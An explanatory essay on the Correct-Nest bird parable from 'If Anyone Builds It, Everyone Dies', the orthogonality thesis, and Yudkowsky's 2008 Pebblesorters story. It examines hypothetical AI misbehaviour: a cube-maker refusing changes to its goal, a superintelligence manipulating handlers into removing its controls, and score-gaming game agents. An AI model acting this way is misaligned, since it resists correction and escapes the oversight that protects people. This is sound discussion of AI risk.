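# The Correct-Nest aliens: a parable about values in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies

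## What the parable says and where it stands in the book

The Correct-Nest aliens are a fictional bird-like species in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book about artificial intelligence that Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published in September 2025. The aliens keep stones in their nests and feel that a nest is correct only if it holds certain numbers of stones, which happen to be prime. Their parable opens the book's fifth chapter, where Yudkowsky and Soares use it to introduce the claim that a value can seem obviously right to every member of one species and hold no interest for another kind of mind, however clever.

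Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the dangers of advanced AI, and Soares is its president. Their main claim is that if anyone builds a superintelligence with methods like today's, then "everyone, everywhere on Earth, will die". A lay reader's review, *If Anyone Builds It Everyone Dies, another semi-outsider review*, quotes the book's definition of a superintelligence as an AI far more capable than any human at "almost every sort of steering and prediction problem". Steering means acting to bring about one outcome rather than another. The AI would not have to hate anyone to cause these deaths. Soares told the host of the *Clearer Thinking* podcast that if AIs do not care about people at all, and use the world's resources for their own ends, "we tend to die as a side effect".

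So a great deal depends on what a superintelligence would care about. Yudkowsky and Soares try to answer that question in Chapters 4 and 5.

### The premise from chapter 4

The argument of Chapter 4, "You Don't Get What You Train For", relies on a comparison between training an AI and biological evolution. One example is the human taste for ice cream. Early humans who sought energy-rich food were more likely to survive. But natural selection acts on drives only through the behaviour they produce, and it left humans with an enjoyment of sugar rather than a desire to consume enough calories, as AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025) explains. For a long time the difference hardly mattered, because sweet food was usually nourishing. Then people gained control over their surroundings and used farms and freezers to make ice cream. Someone who knew only the rules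 of natural selection would have had a hard time predicting that. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025), an essay hostile to the book, uses the same example when it states the book's central analogy.

Yudkowsky and Soares see AI training as a similar process. A model starts out as billions of random numbers, its weights, which determine what output it gives for any input. An automatic procedure then adjusts each weight slightly, according to whether it made the right answer more or less likely, and repeats this billions of times. No engineer writes a goal into the machine. The procedure shapes what the model does, and whatever the model comes to want arises as a by-product, as the sweet tooth did. They conclude that AI companies will end up with "AIs that want weird and surprising stuff instead" of what the companies trained for.

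Chapter 5 takes as a premise the earlier claim that training, like evolution, leaves a mind with preferences that nobody chose for it. These are contingent values, which a mind holds because of the particular history that formed it and could easily have lacked. Most people will accept this about a taste for ice cream more readily than about kindness or happiness, which feel like things any intelligent being would come to value if it thought for long enough. Yudkowsky and Soares seem to have put the parable here to weaken that feeling before they turn to machines.

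### The birds and their stones

*Orthogonality*, a page on the book's own website, summarises the parable. It describes a species of alien birds whose evolution left them with a sense that prime numbers of stones, and no others, are "deeply and intuitively 'correct'" for a nest, so a nest with thirteen stones is correct and one with nine is incorrect. To the birds, this feels like a fact about the nest rather than a preference about decoration.

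A prime number is a whole number above 1 that only 1 and itself divide evenly. Thirteen qualifies, and anyone with a handful of stones can check it. Lay thirteen stones out in two equal rows and one stone is left over. Three rows also leave one over, and so do four. Every other attempt fails too, apart from the trivial ones, a single row of thirteen or thirteen rows of one. Nine fails the birds' test because 9 = 3 × 3, so nine stones make a square of three rows of three. (A human decorator might well prefer the nine.)

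The correct numbers begin 2, 3, 5, 7, 11, 13, 17, 19, 23, 29. The gaps between them follow no pattern that would be easy to pick up, so a bird who sorts nests by feel is getting fairly intricate arithmetic right.

Much of the parable is a conversation between two birds, called Boy-Bird and Girl-Bird on the website, about what minds elsewhere might be like. Girl-Bird says she would be surprised to find aliens with a sense of humor. This troubles Boy-Bird, because if other minds might lack humor, they might also lack any sense of which nests are correct. He asks whether she is one of those people who think the nests they live in are "just arbitrary". She says she is not. She has no doubt that thirteen is correct, but she does not expect a stranger from another planet to care. Boy-Bird thinks the stranger would surely come to agree, given enough time to think about it. Their argument continues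 on the website, where most of Girl-Bird's reasoning appears.

One advantage of using primes, rather than blue or round stones, is that the reader can see the pattern while the birds only feel it. Yudkowsky had used primes in the same way in a 2008 story, *Sorting Pebbles Into Correct Heaps*. A commenter called Unknown, whose remark reappears in a rerun of the story, noticed that the reader can easily tell that the creatures sorting the pebbles are talking about prime numbers, "even though they don't know it". Readers of the 2025 parable can likewise say precisely what the birds are responding to, but cannot feel any pull from it themselves. This is unusual, because people who disagree about ethics can rarely write down in one line the property that the other side cares about.

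Using primes also makes the parable harder to dismiss. If the birds cared about blue stones instead, a reader would see this as a matter of taste and would never be tempted to think that other minds must agree. But mathematics is the first thing that most people would expect to have in common with aliens, and any species that can build a telescope presumably knows that 13 is prime. So if such a species leaves nine stones in its nests, or none, the birds cannot blame ignorance. The visitors understand primes as well as the birds do, but it would not occur to them to use primes to decide how many stones to keep in their homes.

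### Whom the birds stand for

The book relies heavily on stories like this. The Spectator's unfriendly review, *The end is nigh*, complains that every chapter opens with a "Just So Story", and the philosopher William MacAskill called the fiction and parables "a poor substitute for arguments". Lay readers disagree about whether they help. The review *another semi-outsider review*, by a Spanish reader, says that the critics have forgotten whom the book is for, and that the parables give newcomers something concrete to hold on to. *If Anyone Builds It Everyone Dies, a semi-outsider review*, by a reader who enjoyed the book, calls "the parables about birds with rocks in their nests and whatnot" distracting. It also objects that readers have to guess how literally to take the book's analogies.

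Some readers, including the technical writer Tom Johnson, have misread what the birds represent. Johnson's January 2026 review, *Book review of 'If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies'*, gives one of the fuller accounts of the parable in print. Johnson (2026) says that the story goes on for pages, that the aliens do not think of their numbers mathematically, and that a correct number feels right to them in the way that 2 + 2 = 4 feels right to us. He takes the birds to represent the AI, and reads Yudkowsky and Soares as arguing that an AI might develop a value as alien as arranging stones and pursue it "with destructive competence".

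Johnson notes at the top of his page that some of its content is AI-assisted but doesn't mark which parts, so his details need checking against the authors' site. The basic plot is the same in both. The comparison with 2 + 2 = 4 does not appear on the site, and may come from the printed chapter or be an added explanation. His statement that the aliens do not understand why they care fits less well with Girl-Bird, who seems to understand it rather well. She tells her friend that thirteen is the true answer to a question that they are "born to ask by our own natures". The birds in the website's dialogue also show no destructive competence. The most ambitious thing either of them proposes is that rich aliens might spend a tiny fraction of their wealth on correct nests and joke books.

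The larger mistake is about the roles, and the passage after the parable, on page 82, corrects it. Yudkowsky and Soares write that most alien species, if they evolved in anything like the usual way and could then arrange the world to their liking, would probably not fill their homes with large prime numbers of stones. "There are just a lot of other ways to be," they write, and they compare the prediction to saying that your next lottery ticket will lose. They then predict that, similarly, most powerful AIs that come out of anything like current methods "would not choose to build a future full of happy, free people". Whether this prediction is as safe as the one about aliens is a separate and much harder question.

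The two predictions have the same structure, which shows what each part of the parable represents. The birds stand for us, and their correct nests stand for happy, free people. The other alien species, who would never think of counting stones, stand for the AI. If the birds stood for the AI, the first prediction would serve no purpose, because it is about minds that do *not* share the birds' taste.

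A later sentence in the book supports the same reading. The economist Robin Hanson (2025) quotes it in *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?*, a critical post he wrote on the day the book was published. In the quoted passage, Yudkowsky and Soares consider the consoling thought that an AI might at least lead a joyful life once humans are gone, marvelling at the universe and laughing at its humor. They do not expect this any more than they expect the AI to check that each of its homes has a "correct" number of stones. The passage thus includes concern for correct stones, along with joy and laughter, among the things the AI will lack, whereas an AI modelled on the birds would be sure to get its stones right.

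The dialogue on the website fits as well. In it, the birds come to worry about a machine from roughly our position. Towards the end, Boy-Bird gives up on the aliens and asks whether a "mechanical creature" that they might build by accident would listen to reason. Girl-Bird fears that the situation may be even worse there, since making a machine mind would have so little in common with evolution.

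Still, it is easy to read the parable as Johnson does. The birds are aliens with a bizarre goal, and chapter 4 has just told the reader to expect AIs with bizarre goals. The authors also blur the distinction between the birds and AIs a little. On their website, they use the birds to explain the orthogonality thesis, which holds that a mind's intelligence and its ultimate goals can vary separately. If the Correct-Nest aliens got smarter, they "wouldn't suddenly realize that they should care about different stuff instead". The authors think the same would be true of an AI. Birds, humans and machines are alike in this respect, since each has values that came from its own history. But a few paragraphs later, they use tiny cubes of titanium rather than the birds' stones as their example of a strange machine goal.

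The two versions of the parable warn of different things. In Johnson's version, the machine has a craving for stones, or for something equally silly, and people get hurt when it acts on the craving. A reader who takes the story this way might reasonably hope that engineers will notice the craving in time and remove it. In the book's version, the problem is that the AI has no concern for happy, free people. Removing a craving for stones would not give it that concern, just as talking a visiting alien out of its own odd habits would not make it start counting pebbles. This version is also less comfortable to read, because readers have to look at what they care about most and see it for a moment as a visitor might see a nest with thirteen stones in it. Some readers do see that the bird-aliens stand for humans. In a student's reading notes for a course at Bucknell University, *If Anyone Builds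 It, Everyone Dies (Chapters 5 & 6)*, Dineen (2026) puts "humans (or the bird-aliens)" together on one side and artificial intelligence on the other.

The rest of chapter 5 deals with the hopes a reader may still have if an AI won't share our values. *Its Favorite Things*, the book's web page for the chapter, lists questions such as whether an AI would have any motive to wipe us out, whether it would need us, want to trade with us or keep us as pets, and whether it might simply leave us alone in so big a universe. Dineen records that Yudkowsky and Soares address the question of need with the example of horses, which people fed and looked after until they had better ways to get around.

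## How a value can be real to the birds and absent from other minds

Girl-Bird denies that the birds can learn anything about thirteen from the indifference of aliens. In "A Dialogue on Correct Nests, Continued", on the website of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies, she spends most of the conversation defending this position against Boy-Bird's fear that it makes correctness arbitrary.

### Girl-Bird's answer

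Two minds can disagree only if they are answering the same question. When the birds call a number correct, they are responding to a definite property, which readers know as being prime, and thirteen has it. An alien who counted thirteen stones and said they would divide evenly into three rows would be disagreeing with the birds, and would be wrong. An alien who sweeps the stones out to make room for a bed has made no claim about whether their number is correct. Girl-Bird compares this to meeting an alien with no sense of humor, which would help to show that "funny" is "something in us" but would hardly prove that no jokes are funny.

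Boy-Bird objects that next she will tell him all senses of humor are equally good. Girl-Bird replies that his may well be better than most, but that the standard for "better" is also in the birds' minds, not somewhere outside them. Her reply doesn't imply that anything goes, though people often draw that conclusion from the idea that a standard comes from us. A bird who insisted that nine was correct would still be mistaken by the standard he applies to every other nest.

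When Boy-Bird asks whether correctness is arbitrary, Girl-Bird says "No! Well, maybe?" and asks what he means by the word. Boy-Bird loves vanilla bird seed and couldn't make himself prefer chocolate, so his taste is not arbitrary in the sense that he could change it on a whim. But it doesn't bind anyone else, and no argument would make an alien find vanilla delicious. If "arbitrary" means only that some minds would not share the value and would not be mistaken, then Girl-Bird has to accept that the correctness of nests is arbitrary too.

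People also call a choice arbitrary when they expect a reason behind it and find none. Yudkowsky illustrated this sense in a 2012 essay, *By Which It May Be Judged*, with an imaginary machine called Clippy whose only goal is to make paperclips. He says this goal is arbitrary because nothing we would count as a justification supports it. But Clippy ranks actions by its own standard, which Yudkowsky names "clippyflurph", instead of looking for justifications. That standard gives it no reason to preserve life. Yudkowsky and Soares likewise remark on the book's website that an AI could call us arbitrary "right back".

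The bird seed is a weak example in one respect. Nobody minds much if a neighbour prefers chocolate, or if their own tastes change with age, but Boy-Bird would presumably be appalled to stop caring about his nest. Girl-Bird soon offers what she calls "a better way of saying it", using jokes. Good jokes share some complicated property, and a bird's brain works out whether a remark has it. The answer is a matter of fact, and an alien could learn to do the same calculation. The delight that birds take in the result is a further fact about birds, so an alien might predict every laugh at a comedy show without finding any of it funny.

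Yudkowsky's essay treats ethics in the same way. Three people find a pie that belongs to nobody, and one of them, Zaire, wants all of it. Yudkowsky says that in a case this simple, "fair" refers to the arithmetic of dividing the pie equally, which gives each person a third. Zaire cannot change that answer by using the word "fair" for something else. On this view, moral claims are objectively true or false, but their truth has no effect on the world unless some mind works it out and acts on it. Yudkowsky therefore denies being an anti-realist about morality.

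A critic might want more than this from moral truth. The account works just as well with the birds' "correct" in place of "right", so a bird could make the same argument about stones with equal confidence. If humans and birds had to share a planet, the account would not settle whose standard should win. Girl-Bird would probably answer that nothing could settle it. Her argument supports the narrower conclusion that the birds have no reason to stop caring about thirteen just because aliens never cared about it.

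### Why evolution would produce such values

Girl-Bird thinks that humor evolved along "some strange twisty evolutionary pathway" that most species would never take. Yudkowsky and Soares give a similar account of human sympathy in *Human Values Are Contingent*, another page on the book's website. Our ancestors lived among allies and rivals, and did better if they could predict one another. Brains are hard to predict, but each ancestor could use its own, similar brain to guess at a companion's thoughts by pretending to be in the companion's place. This pretence also affected the ancestors' own feelings. Someone who sees a companion drop a rock on his toe automatically imagines what he is feeling, and winces. Natural selection favored the ability to predict others, and sympathy arose as a side effect.

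Yudkowsky and Soares trace friendship to the need for allies in a tribe, and romantic love to our mating patterns. They suggest that these feelings merged into a general goodwill because our ancestors were not yet clever enough to solve such problems by explicit reasoning. Accidents of culture then shaped our values further. They think the Christian belief that all people are equal before God played an important part in ending slavery, and they are not confident that humanity would have ended it otherwise.

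Yudkowsky and Soares offer the story about sympathy as a guess and say that the truth is probably more tangled. Errors in the details would do little damage to their case if the true history also contained steps that another species might not take, but that is harder to check. *Curiosity Isn't Convergent* notes that scientists still debate what humor evolved to do, but also says that its role seems to have been "incredibly specific and rife with contingencies". If nobody knows what humor is for, we can't be very sure that it is rare, because it may serve a need shared by every species that talks.

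Girl-Bird does not think that all values are as fragile as humor. Love and friendship seem "less complicated and contingent" to her, and she could see them arising in quite a few evolved species. Her creators are more pessimistic. They imagine aliens who were good at mathematics before they began to live in large groups, and who evolved exact instincts about kinship (this one shares 50 percent of my origins, that one 12.5) instead of a warmth they could feel toward anybody. They write that they would be saddened but not shocked if only 1 percent of the aliens we met cared about outsiders like us. The two views are compatible, because Girl-Bird is talking about affection in general and her creators are talking about kindness to strangers, which a species of devoted friends could lack.

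### Darwin's hive-bees

In *The Descent of Man* (1871), Darwin wrote that any animal with strong social instincts would, with high probability, "inevitably acquire a moral sense or conscience" once its intellect came close to ours. He argued that hunger is strong for a while, then fades and is hard to recall, whereas the desire for company is always there. So an animal with a good enough memory will remember taking a friend's food, still feel the social instinct it neglected, and be miserable. Once the group has language, its members can tell each other how to behave, and habit strengthens their obedience.

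But Darwin did not expect every such animal to acquire *our* conscience. If people grew up under exactly the same conditions as hive-bees, he wrote, unmarried females would "think it a sacred duty to kill their brothers", mothers would try to kill their fertile daughters, and nobody would think of interfering. Worker bees kill the drones and queens kill their daughter-queens, which Darwin believed helped the hive. His bee-people would feel guilt as we do, but one of them might feel it for having spared a brother. The Correct-Nest aliens are gentler, but they too have a feeling we recognize about something that doesn't evoke it in us.

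Some of Darwin's readers reacted much as Boy-Bird does. According to the Darwin Correspondence Project, The Times condemned his theory for undermining the foundations of social order. The religious writer Frances Power Cobbe feared that its general acceptance would sound "the knell of the virtue of mankind". In his second edition, of 1874, Darwin hoped that few people held their belief in virtue so weakly.

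The philosopher Henry Sidgwick had a subtler objection: "A superior bee, we may feel sure, would aspire to a milder solution". Boy-Bird similarly hopes that his aliens will come round if they think for long enough. Darwin replied that many human societies had dealt with the same problem in ways that included killing infant girls, so he doubted that the bee's method would be any milder. Plenty of societies have since given up infanticide, which is some evidence for Sidgwick, but the people who gave it up had human sympathy for infants to draw on, and a thoughtful bee might have no such sympathy.

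### How much would recur

In convergent evolution, separate lineages arrive at similar solutions because they faced similar problems, as octopuses and vertebrates did with the camera-like eye. Living in groups poses problems too, and Darwin argued that it would favour sympathy, because communities with the most sympathetic members "would flourish best" and raise the most young. He thought he saw such sympathy in birds. He repeats a report of an old and completely blind pelican on a salt lake in Utah, so fat that its companions must have been feeding it for a long time, and another of Indian crows that fed their blind companions. These reports are anecdotes, but birds and mammals diverged so long ago that real sympathy in a pelican would be some evidence for convergence.

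In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), the philosopher Nick Bostrom also expects some overlap. He would not be greatly surprised if an intelligent alien cared about food, injury and the protection of its young. If it belonged to a social species, it might also show loyalty to its group and resent free-riders. A commenter in *[SEQ RERUN] The Bedrock of Morality*, a discussion of an old essay by Yudkowsky, goes further and argues that human morality approximates mathematical truths about how agents can live well and cooperate, much as our counting approximates truths about numbers. For the commenter, this makes morality "a Good Move", unlike a passion for prime numbers of pebbles.

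Others are even more hopeful. Centauri Dreams' *The Goodness of the Universe* (2021) presents the work of John Smart and Clément Vidal, which implies that ethics and empathy may grow naturally out of networked intelligence. Yudkowsky and Soares advise policymakers who find a theory like this persuasive to explain it to a middle-aged evolutionary biologist with "a reputation for quiet competence" and listen to the answer.

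The commenter identifies a real difference between morality and stones, because cooperation helps any social species and a taste for primes does not. But a species can keep its bargains out of affection, or because it has calculated that cheating doesn't pay. An observer could not easily tell which until one partner became too weak to retaliate, when only affection would give the stronger partner a reason to keep the bargain. Darwin observed that animals' sympathy stops at the edge of their own community, and that herds sometimes gore a wounded member to death. Convergence makes it fairly likely that many social aliens would have something we would recognise as loyalty, but it is weaker evidence that their loyalty would extend to us, and very little evidence about laughter.

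### Titanium cubes

After the dialogue, Yudkowsky and Soares turn from what evolution tends to produce to what kinds of mind are possible. To argue for the orthogonality thesis, that intelligence and ultimate goals can vary separately, they ask the reader to imagine someone who must sell large numbers of tiny titanium cubes to feed a family. A competent person could work out how to make the cubes efficiently, and would keep making them despite finding them boring, unless other work would also feed the family. They then ask the reader to imagine a second mind with the same skill at planning, in which the calculations about cubes drive its actions directly. This mind makes cubes without needing to be paid, and boredom doesn't stop it because it doesn't choose its actions by how interesting they are.

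In *Orthogonality Thesis*, a longer treatment, Yudkowsky imagines an alien who offers a million dollars' worth of new wealth for every paperclip. Humans would have no special difficulty working out how to make a lot of paperclips. Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis*, another copy of the article, adds that we would not forget to harvest and eat food in the meantime. It draws a weak conclusion, that at least one possible mind pursues paperclips as its goal, and a strong one, that such a mind need not be twisted, inefficient or defective in any way.

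Boy-Bird would expect a mind like this to reconsider, since he thinks aliens without a sense of humor would eventually notice what they were missing and give themselves one. Girl-Bird can imagine aliens who want to add new goals, but she asks why they would pick ones like humor. In *Curiosity Isn't Convergent*, Yudkowsky and Soares consider whether the cube-maker would choose to be rebuilt to pursue happiness. It correctly foresees that its new self would never want to go back. But it also foresees fewer cubes, because some resources would go to happiness, so it declines. They compare this to a pill that would make you obsessed with titanium cubes above all else. After taking it you would beg to stay that way, but that is no reason to take it now.

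The standard form of the thesis comes from Bostrom's 2012 paper, although Fox and Shulman (2010) had already argued in *Superintelligence does not imply benevolence* that greater intelligence and knowledge need not make a mind more benevolent. Bostrom claims that almost any level of intelligence could in principle go with almost any final goal. For example, a machine might want only to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay. He allows for a few exceptions. A very simple mind may not have enough memory for complicated motives, and an intelligent mind with an urgent desire to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

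Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and finding means to an end. His claim is about which minds could exist. *A Tale of 2.5 Orthogonality Theses* calls it a "very weak thesis" that logic and physics rule out almost no pairing of intelligence and motivation. Yudkowsky and Soares agree that it doesn't establish how hard it would be to give a machine any particular goal.

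### The moral realist's reply

Moral realists believe that some moral claims are true regardless of what anyone wants or feels. They can accept everything Girl-Bird says about vanilla and still think cruelty is different. If it is a fact that cruelty is wrong, a mind far better than ours at discovering facts ought to discover it.

Bostrom considers a related example from the philosopher Derek Parfit. A man cares about his future pain in the ordinary way, unless it will fall on a Tuesday. He would always choose great suffering on a future Tuesday over the mildest pain on any other day, although when Tuesday comes he minds the pain as much as anyone would. Parfit argued that this preference is irrational. One might expect a clever enough man to realize this and drop the preference, and perhaps a superintelligence would also realize that valuing titanium cubes is foolish.

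Recognizing that something is wrong is different from caring about it, so the realist needs a link between the two. Dung, in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* (2024), sets out an argument that he credits to Olle Häggström. It assumes that there are objective moral truths, that a superintelligence would know them, and that moral internalism is true. Moral internalism is the view that nobody can sincerely judge that they ought to do something without having some motivation to do it. Together, these assumptions imply that a superintelligence would want to act morally.

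Dung cites a 2020 survey of philosophers in which about 65 percent of metaethicists, who study the nature of morality, accepted or leaned towards realism. Only about 41 percent accepted or leaned towards internalism, so no more than that can hold both views. The true share is probably lower if, as Dung thinks, being a realist makes a philosopher more likely to reject internalism.

Yudkowsky and Soares don't think that understanding morality would make an AI act morally. They expect that a smart enough cube-maker would be much better than humans at working out which action is the most moral, and write that it "could ace a written exam on ethics". But it would still choose whichever option creates the most cubes. They accept that telling a *person* "you are valuing the wrong things" can work, sometimes to that person's surprise, because people judge their own values in largely similar ways.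 The cube-maker doesn't share these ways of judging, so even a good moral argument wouldn't persuade it.

An internalist may object that a machine like this does not really believe its exam answers, since anyone who believed killing was wrong would feel some reluctance to kill. Dung accepts this for the sake of argument but finds that it doesn't help. Internalists already have to explain amoralists, who might be professors of moral philosophy and yet feel no motivation to act morally. They usually answer that such people say "ought" without making a genuine moral judgement. They can give the same answer about a machine that declares killing wrong and then turns everyone into paperclips, but Dung notes that this "is not comforting."

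The realist might say that a machine incapable of genuine moral judgement is not fully rational. Bostrom can accept this. He says that even if moral facts exist and motivate every fully rational agent, a machine might lack the faculty for grasping them and still be superb at planning, as the man with the strange attitude to Tuesdays might be. So the realist must also assume that no mind could become extremely good at predicting and steering the world without acquiring that faculty and the motives that come with it.

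The philosopher Peter Railton points to the cognitive deficits of psychopaths as evidence that a mind's responsiveness to moral features of the world may develop together with its responsiveness to everything else. Dung replies that moral understanding does not entail moral motivation. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks that knowing ethics makes a mind good, but it may not answer Railton if the responsiveness he describes includes caring about moral features as well as knowing about them.

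Yudkowsky and Soares can accept that moral facts exist, and Yudkowsky's 2012 essay defends a version of them. But they have to assume that skill at planning can exist without the human wants it usually serves. A cube-seller stripped of family, boredom and curiosity must still be able to plan as well as before. This is not obvious, because humans learn much of what they know out of curiosity. They reply that a machine could estimate how useful a piece of information is likely to be and investigate whenever the effort seemed worthwhile. They also point to the chess program Stockfish, which beats the best humans without being happy or sad about it.

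Dung's evidence comes from programs that learn to play video games by maximising a score. They can become very good at maximising it even when it poorly measures what the designers wanted, and some end up moving in circles indefinitely to collect points. But chess and video games are narrow domains, and Dung leaves open whether a machine could learn to handle a wide range of complex real-world tasks no matter what system of rewards it was trained with.

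## The 2008 story of the Pebblesorters and what the retelling changed

Yudkowsky published the story *Sorting Pebbles Into Correct Heaps* on 10 August 2008, seventeen years before the book. It describes a species called the Pebblesorters, who live to make correct heaps of pebbles and scatter incorrect ones, and who trust that any sufficiently clever mind will come to share their values. They cannot explain what makes a heap correct. The correct heaps are those with a prime number of pebbles, but Yudkowsky never uses the word "prime" in the story, and one commenter admitted to missing the pattern until somebody else mentioned it.

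Pebblesorters think the only good reason to eat, mate or take part in the economy is to help them sort pebbles. Nobody knows how this began. The narrator suggests an accident of sexual selection a million years ago, or perhaps more powerful minds who made the species as a work of art and then abandoned it.

### The heaps of 91 and 1957

The earliest Pebblesorters made small heaps, of 23 or 29 pebbles, because they couldn't judge larger ones. Three thousand years ago, the Great Leader Biko made a heap of 91 and proclaimed it correct, and his admirers made many more heaps of that size. Over the following centuries, the best-educated Pebblesorters began to feel that 91 was incorrect. In the end they scattered every heap of 91, including Biko's original, which was made of 91 different gemstones.

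The number 91 is easy to mistake for a prime. It is odd, it doesn't end in 5, and its digits add up to 10, so it isn't a multiple of 3. But 7 × 13 = 91, so 91 pebbles make exactly thirteen rows of seven.

The number 1957 is harder, and two countries fought a nuclear war over it. No prime from 2 to 17 divides it evenly, but the next prime, 19, goes into it exactly 103 times. The war ended when a philosopher named At'gra'len'ley displayed a heap of 103 pebbles and a heap of 19 side by side. Even the philosopher's own country, which had been building heaps of 1957, reluctantly agreed to stop.

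The display works as a proof because it shows the onlookers how to take the large heap apart. They can lay out nineteen rows of 103 pebbles, one row for each pebble in the small heap, and use exactly 1957 pebbles. They can do this without a word for "prime" or a general rule about which heaps are correct. Finding the two numbers is much harder than checking them, so one philosopher can settle a question that two countries had failed to resolve.

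The arithmetic shows only that 1957 pebbles can be arranged in equal rows. The Pebblesorters have to rely on their own intuition to feel that such a heap is incorrect. One commenter found it strange that the display could convince the Pebblesorters when they didn't understand why, and another could not quite believe that a people with computers hadn't discovered the rule. Still, humans often find a moral comparison decisive long before they can state the principle behind it.

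### The Heap Relativists and the majority

After the war, countries avoid taking a position on large heaps. Some philosophers, the Heap Relativists, deny that pebble sorting has ever progressed. They think opinions change at random, and that each age believes it has improved because it condemns the heaps of earlier ages. Other Pebblesorters answer "But… 13!", a very short proof that 91 is incorrect. The relativists reply that finding "13!" persuasive is just another convention.

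The dispute becomes urgent because the Pebblesorters may soon build AIs that can improve themselves. The relativists warn that an AI might form its own culture and decide that heaps of 8 are correct. They say such an AI would be no more right or wrong than the Pebblesorters but would act against Pebblesorter interests. They therefore oppose building any AI unless all the computers have bombs strapped to them, so that the Pebblesorters can force the AI to make heaps of 7.

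Most Pebblesorters find this ridiculous. They are sure that a superintelligence would see at a glance that 8 is incorrect, and that "any mind that stupid is too dumb to be a threat". Likewise, they argue that if Biko had built an AI to make as many heaps of 91 as possible, it would have noticed the error once it became smart enough and rewritten its own goal to favour a more reasonable number, such as 101 or 103.

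The Pebblesorters also have evidence that smarter minds make better heaps. Richer and better-educated civilisations have come to agree about heaps that their ancestors disputed. Their nearest relatives, the Pebpanzees, make heaps of only 2 or 3, and occasionally a stupid one of 9. Fish make no heaps at all. So the Pebblesorters keep throwing algorithms together at random until some kind of intelligence emerges. The story ends, "Smarter minds equal smarter heaps. Why would that trend break?"

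The narrator never contradicts the majority, and even calls their view "common sense". But readers are clever enough to see exactly which heaps are correct, yet have no wish to make any, which points to the flaw in the evidence. The creatures that got better at making heaps already wanted to make them, and intelligence helped them do it. Nothing suggests that a cleverer fish would start making heaps. Biko's machine might well realise that 91 is not prime, but it would have no more reason to change its goal than the titanium-cube maker on the book's website.

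The relativists' warning is the better prediction, but they are wrong about 91. It is 7 times 13 whatever the fashion, so Biko was mistaken by his own standard, just as a bird who insisted on nine stones would be, and scattering his heaps was progress. The relativists notice that another mind might not care which heaps are correct, and wrongly conclude that no heap is really incorrect.

Even the AI the Pebblesorters fear is rather like them, since it still spends its time on heaps but prefers the wrong size. A machine made from random algorithms would more likely have no interest in pebbles. The bombs may not help much either. One commenter proposed controlling an AI the way a farmer controls a bull, with a ring through its nose. Another replied that a superintelligent bull would talk its handler into giving the ring to someone the bull could trick into removing it.

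### What the Pebblesorters mean by "should"

The story belongs to a series of posts that Yudkowsky wrote in the summer of 2008 about what moral words mean. Four days after publishing it, he gave the Pebblesorters their own vocabulary, marked with the letter p. A Pebblesorter *p-should* divide a heap of 38 into two heaps of 19, and to a Pebblesorter this is not at all *p-arbitrary*. Humans can agree that a Pebblesorter p-should do this and still deny that anybody *should* do it.

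Yudkowsky then wrote that humans are better than Pebblesorters because humans care about sentient lives. He readily granted that Pebblesorters are p-better than humans, but insisted that this didn't make him a relativist. Some readers thought it did, because the two positions are symmetrical. Yudkowsky accepts the symmetry, but he doesn't think it gives humans any reason to care about being p-better. The Heap Relativists, by contrast, treat the possibility of a different standard as a reason to doubt their own.

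In *Hot Air Doesn't Disagree*, from the same week, Yudkowsky denies that Pebblesorters make prime heaps because they think everyone should. He compares them with foxes and rabbits, which have opposite aims but aren't arguing. This fits a little awkwardly with the story, where most Pebblesorters expect every clever mind to agree with them. Perhaps he would say that this expectation is only a theory they hold about heaps. Their drive to sort doesn't depend on it, and would presumably survive if an AI proved the theory wrong.

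A commenter on the story raised a more serious objection, doubting that humans share any hidden moral rule, even unconsciously. All Pebblesorters use such a rule, the same one, so their disputes are errors of calculation that greater intelligence would clear up. Another commenter pointed out that human ethics has never had an At'gra'len'ley. If they are right, the story makes moral progress look simpler than it is for us. The warning about AI doesn't depend on a shared rule, though, because a machine could be as indifferent to several conflicting human moralities as to a single one.

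### Would an AI spot the primes?

The best objection in the original comments came from a reader called Unknown. Unknown wrote that a superintelligent AI would easily see that the Pebblesorters were talking about primes, even if they didn't see it themselves. So if they programmed it to make "correct" heaps, it would certainly not make heaps of 8, 9 or 1957. Unknown concluded that people who build an AI able to communicate with humans will give it a similar morality "without even trying".

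The first part of this is convincing. An AI that talked with Pebblesorters about heaps would have to learn which ones they call correct, and "prime" is a very simple rule that fits. It could probably settle their disputes about large heaps as well. One commenter replied by asking whether Unknown, who could tell that 8 was incorrect, would now devote a lifetime to sorting pebbles. If not, the Pebblesorters could hardly be sure that their AI would. Another commenter said that nobody doubts a superintelligence would know what we want, and that the problem is that it might not care.

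A July 2012 rerun, which introduced the story as a parable about a society that doesn't understand its own values, drew a longer reply. In the reply, the Pebblesorters debate whether to switch on their AI. An elder says the AI will make correct heaps, because correctness is so obvious that nothing that smart could miss it. Unknown then gives a better reason, that any machine good enough at finding patterns to be powerful would find the primes, and the critic asks, "What the hell are prime numbers?"

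Unknown can state the rule and see how simple it is, and so has fairly good grounds for confidence, unlike the elder, who has none. According to the reply, we are more like the elder when it comes to human morality. Another participant in the rerun added that even if we can justifiably expect the AI to work out what its makers are doing, we can't assume it will act on that knowledge.

Unknown's argument depends heavily on the condition that the Pebblesorters "programmed the AI to make 'correct' heaps". An AI could learn what "correct" means by studying examples, as a reader does. To make it build correct heaps, the programmers would also have to connect that meaning to the part of the AI that chooses its actions. The Pebblesorters have no plan for this, and without knowing the rule, they would have to specify the goal indirectly. A list of approved heaps would leave out the large ones they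 still disagree about. Telling the AI to make whatever heaps the Pebblesorters approve of would have produced heaps of 91 in Biko's day.

Unknown's objection gives no reason to think that understanding what the makers were trying to say would be enough to make the machine care about it. Unknown is right that if they could get it to care, they would not need to write out the whole rule themselves. The machine could then use its intelligence to correct their mistakes.

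Some commenters wondered how Yudkowsky's own proposal, *coherent extrapolated volition*, would work for the Pebblesorters. It is roughly an AI that does what its makers would want if they knew more and thought faster. One commenter worried that it would sort pebbles and asked whether that would count as a malfunction. Another had "assumed that would mean it was working well".

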